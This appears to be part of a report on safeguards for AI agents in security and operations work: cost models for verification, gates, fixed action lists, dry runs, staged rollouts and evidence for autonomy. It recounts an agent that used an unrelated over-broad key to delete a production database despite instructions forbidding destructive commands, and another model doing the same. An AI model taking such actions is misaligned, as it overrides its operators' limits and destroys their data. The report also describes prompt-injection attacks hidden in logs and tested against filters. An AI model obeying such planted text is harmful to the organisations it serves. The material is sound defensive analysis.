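If the company acts at once, it loses $W$ whenever the verdict is wrong, so its expected loss is

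$$(1-p)W.$$

If it checks first, it still acts on the wrong verdicts that the check misses, and any real attack continues in the meantime. Its expected loss is then

$$(1-p)(1-s)W + p\,d\,t + c.$$

Checking first is cheaper when this amount is below $(1-p)W$, which simplifies to

$$(1-p)\,s\,W > p\,d\,t + c.$$

A check is worth the delay when the amount the company expects to save by preventing wrong actions exceeds the expected damage during the delay plus the cost of the check.

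To see how this works, take invented values of $p = 0.9$, $s = 0.8$, $d = \$500$ and $c = 0$:

| Check | Cost of a wrong action ($W$) | Expected saving | Expected cost of delay | Check first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-second automated check | $20,000 | $1,600 | $75 | Yes |
| Fifteen-minute human review | $20,000 | $1,600 | $6,750 | No |
| Ten-second automated check | $200 | $16 | $75 | No |

With $W$ at $20,000, a check is worthwhile if it takes less than about three and a half minutes. The $200 action might be to end the administrator's login session, in which case she would lose a few minutes if she is innocent. For that action, it makes sense to act first and check afterwards.

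A check as quick as the one in *SENTINEL-RL* would delay the response only long enough to allow about 53 cents of damage. Even for the $200 action, the check would save more than it cost if it caught more than one wrong verdict in 38.

The same calculation works for system failures, where $d$ is easier to estimate because a shop knows what it normally sells in a minute. Suppose slow payments lose the online shop $300 a minute, the new release is 70 per cent likely to be at fault, and a needless rollback would cost $5,000. Comparing servers on the old and new versions takes two minutes and catches 80 per cent of mistakes. The expected saving is $1,200 and the delay costs $420, so the engineer should compare the servers first.

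### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the check never rejects a correct verdict. Suppose instead that it rejects a share $r$ of them, and that each rejection costs a further $L$ because the attack continues until someone notices. The condition becomes

$$(1-p)\,s\,W > p\,(d\,t + r\,L) + c.$$

If the check wrongly rejects a correct attack verdict and the attack runs for another two hours, $L$ is $60,000. The ten-second check is then worth running before the $20,000 action only if it rejects fewer than about 2.8 per cent of correct verdicts. SAURON met this demanding standard in the test by Sanayei and colleagues, but the rival checker, Gandalf, did not.

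A company can relax the standard by changing what happens after a rejection. If the alert goes straight to an analyst who corrects the mistake within 15 minutes, $L$ falls to $7,500. The check would then be worthwhile even if it rejected a fifth of correct verdicts.

The rule also treats every minute of an attack as equally damaging, which is seldom true. If the thief on the finance server finished copying the payroll files at 02:55, isolating the server at 03:20 won't undo the theft. The need to act quickly then depends on what else the thief could do from there. An intruder about to encrypt the company's files may have done no damage yet, but could do most of it in the next few minutes.

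Whether a check is worth the delay also depends on the time of day. In Sophos' data, attackers launched 88 per cent of ransomware outside business hours, when fewer analysts are on duty and a human review probably takes longer. Isolating an office server also tends to disrupt less work at 03:00 than at 09:00, as long as somebody can reconnect it by morning. Both are reasons to act first and check afterwards at night, on systems that nobody needs until the next day.

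Closing an alert requires a different calculation. If the alert really is harmless, there is no attack for the check to prolong, so $pdt$ drops out and the condition is just

$$(1-p)\,s\,W > c,$$

where $W$ is now the cost of leaving an attack undetected. Suppose one dismissal in 5,000 hides an attack that will cost $50,000. A check that catches 80 per cent of such mistakes is worth $8 per alert. That is far more than the 11 cents AIDA spent on a whole investigation, but less than ten minutes of an analyst's time at $60 an hour. The speed of attackers is therefore no reason to skip an automated check before closing an alert.

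### Why a model's confidence is not $p$

A language model's stated confidence in its verdict can be used as $p$ only if it is calibrated. For example, about nine in ten of the verdicts the agent gives at 90 per cent confidence should be right. Vallabhaneni and colleagues call their system's confidence calibrated but report no test of its calibration.

A few memorable mistakes can't show how often an agent is wrong. AIDA's Strategist was 95 per cent confident in its wrong verdict on the mail server, but a calibrated agent would also get one in 20 such verdicts wrong. A company has to follow up many verdicts to find out whether its agent gets one in 20 wrong or ten in 20.

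An agent that was well calibrated in testing can still be badly overconfident in use, because the base rate, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is usually tiny. Suppose it is 0.2 per cent, and a detector catches 97 per cent of attacks while raising false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless alerts. Out of 100,000 alerts, the detector catches 194 of the 200 attacks and raises 998 false alarms on the other 99,800. Only 194 of its 1,192 alarms are right, or about 16 per cent.

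That difference reverses the decision about the fifteen-minute review. With $p$ at 0.9, the review cost more than it saved. With $p$ at 0.16, the expected saving rises to about $13,400 and the delay costs about $1,200, so the company should wait for the analyst.

Real base rates can be far below 0.2 per cent. CrowdStrike's threat hunters receive 14 million leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 142,000 leads. A lead is a weaker signal than most alerts, so the base rate at an ordinary security centre would be higher. If attacks were as rare as one in 142,000, a detector with the accuracy above would be right in only about one alarm in 1,500.

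For the same reason, a company can't take $p$ from a published test. On login records not used in its training, 91 per cent of *SENTINEL-RL*'s alarms were correct. If the odds that an alert was an attack were a tenth of those in the test, and the system otherwise performed as well, that figure would drop to about 50 per cent.

The right value of $p$ varies between alarms, so an average such as 16 per cent won't suit every one. A login from an unknown device calls for a higher $p$ than a login from the administrator's usual laptop. The most useful estimate comes from the company's own past cases, grouped by type of alarm and by how confident the agent was.

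A rough estimate of $p$ is often enough. In the $20,000 example, the fifteen-minute human review is worthwhile if $p$ is below about 0.68, and the ten-second automated check if $p$ is below about 0.995. A company that can't tell whether $p$ is 0.3 or 0.9 should still run the automated check, but it needs a better estimate to decide on human review.

### Acting reversibly first

A company can take a quick, easily reversed step against the attacker and then carry out the full check. On the finance server, it might block outbound traffic immediately and have an analyst phone the administrator before anyone isolates the machine.

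Suppose that this block costs $200 if the verdict is wrong and stops 90 per cent of the damage if it is right. With the other values as before, the expected losses are:

| Course of action | From wrong actions | From damage during the check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate at once | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Ten-second check, then isolate | $400 | $75 | $475 |
| Fifteen-minute review, then isolate | $400 | $6,750 | $7,150 |
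| Block traffic at once, fifteen-minute review, then isolate | $420 | $675 | $1,095 |

A reversible block allows time for human review, but a good automated check is faster. The block is therefore most useful when only a person can settle the question, for instance because no record shows who was using the account.

Blocking the outside address also has to stop at least about 77 per cent of the damage; otherwise, the company would do better to isolate the server at once. Attacking agents make partial measures like this less reliable. *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* describes a campaign against Argentine medical organisations in which an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a defence blocked its first attempt, and obtained five scrambled passwords from a central server 17 minutes later. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* mentions a ransomware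 campaign in which an agent repaired its own failed login in 31 seconds. Such an agent might get around a block on one address before an analyst could open the alert.

People also disagree about which actions are reversible. Vallabhaneni and colleagues let their system quarantine an email inbox once the critic has approved, but they class disconnecting a machine as irreversible and require a person to authorise it. An article in SC Media calls quarantining a computer partly reversible, because reconnecting it to the network causes some disruption. An engineer could reconnect the finance server in a minute, but that wouldn't undo a payroll run that had failed in the meantime. It is safer to judge an action by the harm it will have done by the time someone reverses it. The controls on live changes deal with whether the reversal itself works.

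### Attackers can provoke a response

An attacker can also trigger an automatic response on purpose. Suppose the company's agent locks any account that appears to be under attack. On the morning of payroll, an outsider who knows the administrator's username enters a series of wrong passwords. The agent locks the administrator out, which stops the payroll run even though the outsider never broke into anything.

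The verdict is right that someone is attacking the account, so checking it more carefully wouldn't help. The cost rule fails here because it counts a loss only when the verdict is wrong and treats $W$ as fixed, although the attacker can choose the moment when $W$ is highest.

The defence has to limit the action. The company could require a second factor for the next login instead of locking the account, exempt a few critical accounts from automatic locking, or cap the number of automatic actions in an hour. *SENTINEL-RL* includes rate limits. Its design also calls for testing each containment step on a simulated copy of the network, to catch mistakes such as quarantining the only DNS server.

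An attacker could exploit a cap by using up the hour's allowance of automatic actions with decoys and then starting the real attack. The response to that attack would have to wait for a person. A company could reduce this risk by setting separate caps for minor and disruptive actions, so that responses to a flood of suspicious logins could not use up the allowance for isolating servers.

The objection to automatic actions is strongest when the action itself is disruptive. Ending a single session gives an attacker very little, but isolating part of a production network may do more harm than the attacker could have done alone.

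### Speed or corroborating evidence?

Several companies argue that human approval is too slow. Palo Alto Networks says the first minutes after a break-in can determine whether it becomes a serious breach, and urges security teams to use AI to contain threats "at machine speed". Kutscher recommends treating even routine malware alerts as urgent, because another group may be about to use the same access. *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* says that even CrowdStrike's old target of detecting a threat in one minute, investigating it in ten and dealing with it in 60 is now too slow.

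Waiting can also do harm when no particular attack is under way. A writer from Exaforce, which sells an AI platform for investigating alerts, reports in Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* that many organisations adopted such tools because alerts would otherwise have gone uninvestigated.

The measured times support part of this argument. Cyberbit's teams took a median of 71 minutes to respond after detecting the attack, and the fastest quarter of the intrusions Palo Alto Networks studied went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes. A company that relied on people to approve every containment step would probably be too late in many of those cases. It would have more time in the typical Sophos case, where theft came on the fourth day, if it noticed the intruder before then.

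The opposing view is that some actions need corroborating evidence however confident the model is. The SC Media article illustrates this with an automated system that isolated part of a production network at 03:14 because a model had scored the traffic as suspicious. Six hours later, reviewers couldn't find out why, because the system had kept only the time and the action, not the score or the traffic records.

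The article argues that confidence is the wrong basis for deciding whether to act, since a 98 per cent score is still only an inference. It would decide by the cost of a mistake and by whether anyone can undo it, and would name the record required for each kind of action beforehand:

| Action | Cost if wrong | Record required |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert's priority | Negligible | None |
| Block one outside address | Low to moderate | In some cases, a record of the connection and the amount of data sent |
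| Quarantine one computer | Disruption on that computer | A lookup of a suspicious internet name and a record of the connection that followed |
| Isolate part of a production network | High | Captured traffic, or full connection records from several machines |

The cost rule supports most of this, though it doesn't make confidence irrelevant. Suppose isolating the network wrongly would cost $2 million and the verdict really is 98 per cent likely to be right. With $s$ at 0.8 and $d$ at $500 a minute, the check is worth a delay of up to about 65 minutes. If the attacker were about to encrypt every machine on the network, $d$ might be a hundred times larger, and the check would be worth a delay of only about 40 seconds.

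The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly talking about different checks. Those who argue for speed object to waiting for people. A program may retrieve a connection record in seconds, and that delay gives almost no advantage to an intruder who takes 72 minutes. But if the telemetry arrives late, waiting 15 minutes for a record takes as long as asking an analyst.

A company therefore needs to decide in advance what its system does when the record is missing. An Exaforce article recommends asking vendors whether missing data makes the system pause or carry on. For a $200 action, carrying on is reasonable. For the finance server, the company could block outbound traffic while it waits. For a whole production network, the system should normally pause and call someone, unless waiting would clearly do more damage than acting.

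Few organisations seem to have automated even the narrower task of stopping their own AI agents. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 11 per cent said they automatically block an agent that acts outside its job, while 38 per cent wait for a person to approve the action and 24 per cent only log it, according to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*.

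The system could have remedied the failure at 03:14 without delaying its response, by saving the score and the traffic records when it isolated the network. Reviewers could then have judged the decision the next morning, even if nobody could check it during the night.

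## What is checked between an accepted verdict and a change to a live system?

A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a successful repair. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents diagnose and repair faults in test systems, repairs worked 68 to 89 per cent of the time after a correct diagnosis, depending on the agent, and 22 to 62 per cent of the time after a wrong one. Some repairs worked despite a wrong diagnosis because the agent applied a remedy that suited the symptom, and others because it saw the fault persist and tried again. One agent averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. On a live system, customers would have been exposed to each failed attempt.

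Suppose further checks in the slow-release case confirm that the new payment version, 8.2, is at fault because it opens too many database connections. Rolling back to version 8.1 is a reasonable remedy, but it can still go wrong. The agent might choose the wrong target and roll back the test copy of the service, which would leave customers waiting. It might act too broadly and undo everything released at 14:00, including a security fix to the login page. Or the rollback might be out of date if an engineer raised the connection limit at 14:22 and payments recovered before the agent acted at 14:25.

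### Proposing and executing

Bilal and colleagues apply their distinction between reading, proposing and executing to an agent's tools. An agent with tools only for reading and proposing can specify a complete rollback but can't execute it. A separate program, the executor, holds the credentials and accepts only structured proposals, such as "payment service, production, from 8.2 to 8.1". Other programs can check each field of these proposals, which they couldn't do with a free-text request like "undo the latest release".

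An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that a policy layer should decide whether to authorise an action and record the policy version, the inputs and any human approval. An agent may look for another way to carry out a refused action, so the executor should report refusals to a person as well as to the agent.

The separation works only if the agent has no other way to make changes. An agent that can run any command on an engineer's laptop and read the passwords stored there can make changes even if its official tools don't allow them.

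### The gate

Between the proposal and the executor, Bilal and colleagues place a gate, which they write as

$$g: (a, E, \Pi, \mathcal{I}) \mapsto \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}.$$

Here $a$ is the proposed action, $E$ the evidence trace, $\Pi$ the policy and $\mathcal{I}$ the invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. For the rollback, they might be:

| Input | Content for the payment service |
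|---|---|
| Action $a$ | Replace 8.2 with 8.1 on 20 production servers, starting with one |
| Evidence trace $E$ | Payment times on servers running each version, and database connection counts |
| Policy $\Pi$ | An on-call engineer must approve changes to payments, and nobody may change them during the nightly accounts run |
| Invariants $\mathcal{I}$ | At least 15 servers accept payments at all times, and every stored order stays readable |

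The gate belongs to a longer procedure that starts with an incident and a set of limits on tool calls, text, time and risk. In each round, the surrounding system does the following:

1. It checks the stop rules. If the agent has used up a budget, lacks required evidence or keeps getting contradictory results, the system hands the case to a person or rolls back.
2. The agent makes a plan, and the system checks the plan against policy. A plan that fails goes to a person.
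3. The system takes the plan's tool calls in order. It refuses any tool the agent isn't permitted to use and stops if a call would exceed the budget.
4. If a call would change a live system, the gate must allow it. Otherwise the system rejects the action, suggests safer alternatives and calls a person.
5. The system runs the call, adds the result to the evidence trace and updates the working explanations before going on to the next call.

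The system checks the stop rules only at the start of a round, so it continues through a plan even if an early result undermines the remaining steps. Suppose the plan is to compare servers on the two versions and then roll back. If both versions turn out to be equally slow, the rollback still reaches the gate. The gate stops it only if one of its rules checks the comparison's result.

The risk limit is also hard to apply. Bilal and colleagues require that the probability that an action violates the policy or an invariant stay below a threshold $\epsilon$. They add that someone has to estimate this probability on a stated set of incidents, with an independent way of detecting violations. The shop can't get the estimate by asking the model how risky the rollback is.

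Bilal and colleagues propose the procedure as a design, and none of the studies they reviewed tested it. An engineer who built it would still have to decide what happens when two changes overlap or a tool fails halfway through. The procedure also might not finish, since an agent that kept producing empty plans would never use up its budget.

A gate is sound if every action it allows satisfies the policies and invariants it models. Bilal and colleagues list what even a sound gate can't guarantee, and the rollback could fail in each of these ways:

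- **State outside the model.** The refund service relies on a feature that only 8.2 has, but nobody told the gate about it.
- **Stale evidence.** The gate counts 20 servers, but the shop has since moved five of them to other work.
- **A defect in the checker.** The gate compares version numbers as text and treats 8.10 as older than 8.2.
- **Failure of the tool that acts.** The deployment tool reports success but changes only 17 servers.

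A sound gate can also allow a useless action. Rolling back a version that had nothing to do with the slowdown may satisfy every policy and invariant, so the gate doesn't replace the checks on the diagnosis.

Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* describes and tests Agent-Lock, a similar gate for security agents. Agent-Lock can allow an action, block it or send it to a person. It always blocks attempts to shut down or isolate the most critical machines, such as the servers that control company accounts, and it treats any machine missing from the inventory as critical. It requires trusted evidence for actions such as blocking an address. It also calls a person after more than three medium-risk actions in under a minute, a rule meant to catch a series of individually minor steps.

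Addington tested the checks on single actions with GPT-4 and 50 synthetic cases, each run five times:

| | No gate | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response to a real threat | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Harmful or wrong action on unusual but low-risk activity | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Harmful or wrong action on manipulated logs | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Checking only a proposal's format helped little, because a bad decision can still have the right format. Agent-Lock's own checks added an average of 54 milliseconds, so they would hardly delay the response to an attack.

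When Addington switched off the check on where evidence came from, eight of the ten attacks that planted instructions in the logs succeeded. Those eight are more than half of the 15 manipulated cases, yet the agent with no gate at all went wrong in only 22 per cent of them. These results are hard to reconcile, though the two tests may have counted successes differently.

Agent-Lock also depends on correct labels for machines. It copies them from the company's inventory every hour and may then reuse a stored copy for another hour, so a label could be nearly two hours old. If the company started using a spare machine to run its accounts during an emergency, Agent-Lock might allow an agent to isolate that machine because its label was out of date.

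### A fixed list of actions

A simpler restriction is to let the agent choose only from a short list of actions. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a security system that works this way. Its model can request to block an address, end a program, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the system's managers have prepared. The model supplies the target of the action but never writes the command itself.

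A central manager checks that the request is on the list and that the target has the right form, for example that an address to be blocked is an internet address. It puts the target into a prepared command for the machine's operating system, then scans the result for forbidden programs and for characters that could insert a second command. Software on the affected machine runs the command. The manager also limits how many actions it sends in each cycle and how soon it can repeat an action on the same target.

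A separate filter, built with the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, screens everything going to and from the model. Logs can contain text written by outsiders, so before the model reads a log line, the filter uses a model to judge whether the line only describes an attack or contains instructions from an attacker. The filter also screens the answer for private data.

To test the filter, Koutidis and colleagues took 150 prompts from three public collections of attacks on language models and hid them in web requests, system logs and login banners. They disguised 50 further variants with lookalike letters, encoding, invisible characters or false system labels. They used 1,000 real log lines as harmless material.

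Without the filter, the model recognised 50 of the 200 malicious lines (25 per cent). With it, the system recognised 189 (94.5 per cent) and wrongly blocked one harmless line, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Because that rate is based on a single line, the true rate could be several times higher. The test material came mostly from general collections, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the system would recognise a line written for this setting, such as a false note that a backup is under way.

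The filter also raised the median time per call from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because a harmless line needs three model calls, one after another. Using a small model to screen lines first brought the median down to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58 per cent.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 5.5 per cent chance of getting past the filter and the attempts are independent, there is a 68 per cent chance that at least one of 20 will succeed. The fixed list limits what a successful attempt can achieve.

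Koutidis and colleagues tested the list separately, with 54 staged alerts from three kinds of attack. The model proposed 41 actions:

| Attack | Proposed actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 36 requests to block an address | Correct action and target |
| Malicious program | One request to end a program | Correct action, wrong target |
| Misuse of a valid account | Four requests to block an address | The expected action was to disable the account |

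They conclude that the design kept both kinds of failure contained, which is somewhat generous. They ran the system in a mode that required human approval for every action, and none was carried out. The format check would have rejected the wrong target in the second row because it wasn't a valid program number. But nothing in the design would have corrected the third row, since blocking an address was on the list and the intruder could have logged in again from another address.

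A format check can't catch a correctly formatted mistake either. The bank's address is a valid internet address, but blocking it would stop every payment in the shop. Catching this mistake requires checking the target against a list of systems that the agent may not touch.

The actions listed in this system are mostly for containment, and none of them undoes a release. For the slow-release case, the shop could add "return one service to an earlier version", with the service, environment and version as arguments. The executor would accept only services the agent is responsible for and versions that have already run in production. This would rule out the rollback of everything released at 14:00.

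### Credentials and dry runs

The executor's credentials should allow only what the task requires. If its key can change only the payment service in production, a mistake in the list or the gate can't affect the login page. An executive at the security company Mondoo argues in TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities* that an agent assigned to a test environment should never receive credentials that give access to production.

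A dry run carries out or simulates the change where it can do no harm. Network engineers already do dry runs, and Bilal and colleagues draw on two of their tools. Batfish takes a proposed configuration and computes how the network would forward traffic before anyone installs it. VeriFlow sits between the network's controller and its devices and blocks unsafe rules. Both can catch mistakes made by a person or an agent.

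The steps of a change matter as well as its final state. Rolling back all 20 payment servers at once might produce a correct final state but leave no server to take payments while they restart. A dry run that examined only the final state would miss this outage.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe a system that tries containment steps on a copy of the network and attaches the predicted impact to the incident record. But a copy can differ from the live system. For example, a rollback may work on a test database with 500 orders and time out on the real one with 50 million.

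### Checking again at the moment of execution

Minutes may pass between collecting the evidence and taking the action, especially if a person has to approve the action. *Agent Harness Awareness* (Agrawal and Nagpal, 2026) proposes a design in which the software that runs an agent's tools measures the current state and gives the model a short, dated summary. After the model chooses an action, the software checks the state again and either carries out the action or safely rejects it.

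A test of the first part of this design required three current models to fetch a customer record by one of two equivalent routes, or wait. Each model saw the task alone, with a neutral status report, or with a true one. Across 216 decisions, the models completed the task 65.3 per cent of the time with no report, 69.4 per cent with the neutral report and 95.8 per cent with the true one. The three failures with true reports were decisions to wait when both routes were in poor condition, which may have been sensible.

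In a smaller test on real network connections, the models chose a working route in nine of nine cases with true information and five of nine with neutral information. These results show that models use fresh facts well in a simple choice. Agrawal and Nagpal didn't test the second check, which happens just before execution, and leave it to future work.

The second check can be simple if the approval records the conditions it depends on. The engineer at the shop might approve the rollback "while the payment service runs version 8.2 with settings revision 311". When a colleague raises the connection limit at 14:22, the revision becomes 312. The executor compares the revision numbers at 14:25, finds a mismatch and sends the proposal back. If the comparison and the rollback are separate steps, someone can still alter the settings between them, so the deployment system should ideally perform both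 as one operation.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors and controls in long agent tasks, describes a service that rejects out-of-date proposals at the last moment in this way. It also covers the case where the connection drops and the executor can't tell whether its command ran. Retrying is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt never ran, if running the command twice has the same effect as running it once, or if the system discards duplicates. For example, "Set the payment service to version 8.1" is safe to repeat, but a second "Go back one version" would install 8.0.

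### Staged rollout and rollback

A staged rollout changes a small part of the system first, so that a mistake affects few customers. The review bundle for the slow-release case proposed changing one server and waiting ten minutes. Whether ten minutes is enough depends on traffic. If a fault makes a share $q$ of payments fail, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ payments is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

Suppose each of the 20 servers handles six payments a minute. One server handles 60 in ten minutes, so a fault that breaks 1 per cent of payments would go unseen 55 per cent of the time. The shop would need about 300 payments for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, which would take 50 minutes on one server.

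Waiting costs money because the other servers stay slow. At the earlier figure of $300 a minute for the whole shop, 50 minutes with 19 slow servers would cost $14,250. The engineer could instead apply the change to one server for ten minutes and then to five for another eight, which would also give 300 payments but cost about $4,650.

The trigger for reversing the change needs the same care. The bundle's rule was to restore the new version if more than 1 per cent of payments fail. With only 60 payments, a single failure is 1.7 per cent, which is enough to set off the trigger. If 0.5 per cent of payments normally fail because of declined cards, this would happen about a quarter of the time even when the change was harmless. A better rule would require a minimum number of failures and compare the changed server with the unchanged ones over the same minutes.

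Some actions can't be tried on a small scale first. The finance server is one machine, and the company either isolates it or doesn't. For such an action, safety has to depend more on the checks beforehand and on being able to undo it.

A plan to reverse a change may fail. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) discusses agents that update themselves, but its advice on rollback also applies here. It treats rollback as a tested procedure, which may have to restore data formats and settings along with the old software. Vallabhaneni and colleagues require their agent to write a reversal script for every action, which an analyst can run with one click. The script needs its own dry run, because the same agent writes the action and the script, and if it has mistaken the target, the script may reverse the wrong thing.

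Other effects reach outside the system. If a faulty change charges 40 customers twice, restoring the earlier version won't return their money. The shop has to issue refunds, an example of what engineers call compensating actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system called Planarian that records a compensating action for each remote change and runs these actions during a rollback. This works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds. According to the same paper, restoring an agent to an earlier point can also make it repeat outside actions, unless there is a record of which ones it already took. For example, an agent restored to a point before the refunds might issue them again.

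### Did the change work?

A tool's report of success is weak evidence that anything changed. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer of the hosting company Railway describes trying to delete an unused storage volume. Railway's command-line tool and API both reported that the volume was deleted, but it still appeared in the list. An agent that relied on those messages would have marked the task complete.

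After the rollback, the executor or a separate monitor should read the version number from each server and measure payment times from the request traces. The measurements should come from a source the agent can't change and should continue for longer than the fault takes to return. Version 8.2 took ten minutes to build up too many connections, so a two-minute test would be weak evidence that the rollback worked.

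Recovery can also be a coincidence. If payments speed up on all 20 servers when only one has gone back to 8.1, the rollback probably wasn't the reason. Staging the change lets the shop make this comparison without extra work.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 (on the 24th, according to the AI Incident Database), an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. There are two first-hand accounts, both by people with an interest in who is blamed. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the agent's actions. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database.

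Crane was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the company's test environment when it found that some credentials didn't match, and it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a key to Railway's systems and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had stored the key there for managing web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent one command, which Crane says took nine seconds, and Railway's interface deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation.

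The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked why it had deleted the database anyway, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. That explanation came after the deletion, so it isn't reliable evidence of why the agent acted. The mismatch the agent noticed may still have been real, but deleting a production database was the wrong way to fix it.

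PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the next day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April announcement of the recovery.

Crane wrote his account before the recovery, and it differs from Abdelwahab's on important points. Crane says the volume's backups were deleted with it, but Abdelwahab says the command only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate copies in case of disaster. Crane also says customers couldn't limit what a key could do. Abdelwahab says they could limit one to a workspace, a project or an environment, but admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

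| Control | Effect it would have had on this deletion |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | In place, and failed |
| Fixed list of actions | Would have stopped it, if the agent had no other route to Railway |
| Check of the target | A format check would have passed, but looking up the volume's environment would have exposed the mistake |
| Narrow credentials | A key that could change only web addresses would have stopped it |
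| Dry run | Would have exposed the mistake if it listed the services using the volume |
| Staged rollout | Not possible for a single volume |
| Delayed deletion | Might not have prevented an outage, but would have made the data easy to restore |
| Test of the outcome | Would only have reported the damage |

Narrow credentials would have been the most direct protection, but Abdelwahab describes limits only on which part of the account a key can reach and mentions none on the type of action. If Crane needed the key for production web addresses, a key limited to production might still have been able to delete the production database. Crane's demand that customers also be able to limit keys by operation is therefore reasonable.

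Human approval might have helped, depending on what the approver saw. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, which few people would recognise as the live database. Crane proposes a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email.

Railway already delayed customers' deletions on its website by 48 hours, but the agent used an older route that lacked this protection. Abdelwahab explains that the delayed-deletion code deletes a volume immediately if the request doesn't ask for a delay or lacks certain details. It would be safer to delay by default whenever anything is missing. After the incident, Railway (2026) also applied the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

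Stronger models haven't removed the problem. In July 2026, the Russian site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

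## How much evidence justifies letting an agent act without prior approval?

An organisation can stop requiring approval for one kind of action at a time, once it has evidence that the agent rarely makes the mistake that matters for that action, such as closing an alert about a real attack or isolating a healthy server. Real attacks are rare among alerts, and most organisations see too few to prove a low miss rate from the agent's track record alone. They therefore have to combine that record with staged attacks, audits and limits on what the agent may do.

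### From replay to acting alone

A company typically extends an agent's authority in four stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Investigates past cases with known answers | Some old telemetry is gone, and some of the "known" answers are wrong |
| Running alongside people | Gives verdicts on live alerts, but nobody acts on them | Analysts and the agent may miss the same attack |
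| Acting with approval | Proposes actions and carries out the ones a person approves | Reviewers may approve without checking |
| Acting alone on one class of action | Acts within set limits while people audit a sample | Mistakes take effect before anyone finds them |

Replay is safe and requires few resources, but the company needs all the telemetry from the period. If it saved only the records that the original analyst requested, an agent that runs a better query will get no results.

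When the agent runs alongside people, analysts should record their verdicts before seeing the agent's. Otherwise they may adopt its answer, making agreement between them and the agent look higher than it is. During the approval stage, the company should count a proposal as an error whenever a reviewer had to correct it, even if the corrected action worked.

The approval stage adds little evidence about alert dismissals, because reviewers have nine seconds for each one, which is too short to check it. Most of the evidence for dismissals has to come from the other stages.

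*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance led by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and announced by CISA in May 2026, also recommends increasing an agent's access and independence in phases. It advises using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw them.

### How many attacks make a track record?

Let $m$ be the share of real attacks that the agent misses. If the attacks are independent, the probability that it catches all $n$ of them is $(1-m)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $m$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

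$$m_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To claim a miss rate below 1 per cent, a company therefore needs about 300 attacks with no misses. If 0.2 per cent of alerts are attacks, it has to process about 150,000 alerts to see that many. Each miss raises the requirement:

| Attacks missed | Attacks needed to claim under 1 per cent | Alerts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 150,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 238,000 |
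| 2 | 630 | 315,000 |
| 3 | 775 | 388,000 |

The median organisation in a survey for Prophet Security, which sells AI tools for SOCs, receives roughly 100 alerts a day (Kohgadai, 2026, *State of AI in the SOC 2026*). At that rate, receiving 150,000 alerts would take more than four years, and the organisation would probably replace the model several times before then.

A good agent can also fail such a test. One that misses 0.5 per cent of attacks has only a 22 per cent chance of catching 300 in a row. A company that expects this performance should plan a larger test that allows a few misses, and set the rules before it starts. If it instead tests ten versions of the agent, each with a true miss rate of 1 per cent, and deploys any version that catches 300 out of 300, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass by luck.

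The calculation also assumes that each attack alert is a separate test. One intruder can set off dozens of alerts, and an agent that misreads one of them may misread them all. If 300 alerts come from ten attacks and the agent treats all the alerts from an attack alike, the company has only ten tests. With no misses in ten, the upper bound on the miss rate is 26 per cent. For the same reason, the 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH, which came from one four-day scenario, are much weaker evidence than 225 separate tests would be.

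A 1 per cent limit may be stricter than necessary. If the company's analysts miss 5 per cent of attacks, or never open a third of their alerts, an agent that misses 3 per cent would be an improvement. Testing the agent on about 60 attacks without a miss is enough to support a claim that its miss rate is under 5 per cent. However, an agent's mistakes may be easier to exploit than those of several analysts, because an attacker who finds a trick that fools the agent can use it every time.

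For an action such as isolating a server, the error to measure is a wrong isolation, so the company has to count isolations instead of attacks. If the agent isolates five servers a month, it would need five years without a mistake for the company to claim an error rate below 1 per cent. A company can't use its own record to justify letting the agent take such a rare action without approval. It can keep requiring approval, or replace the action with a smaller one, such as blocking the server's outbound traffic for an hour.

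### Accuracy and missed attacks

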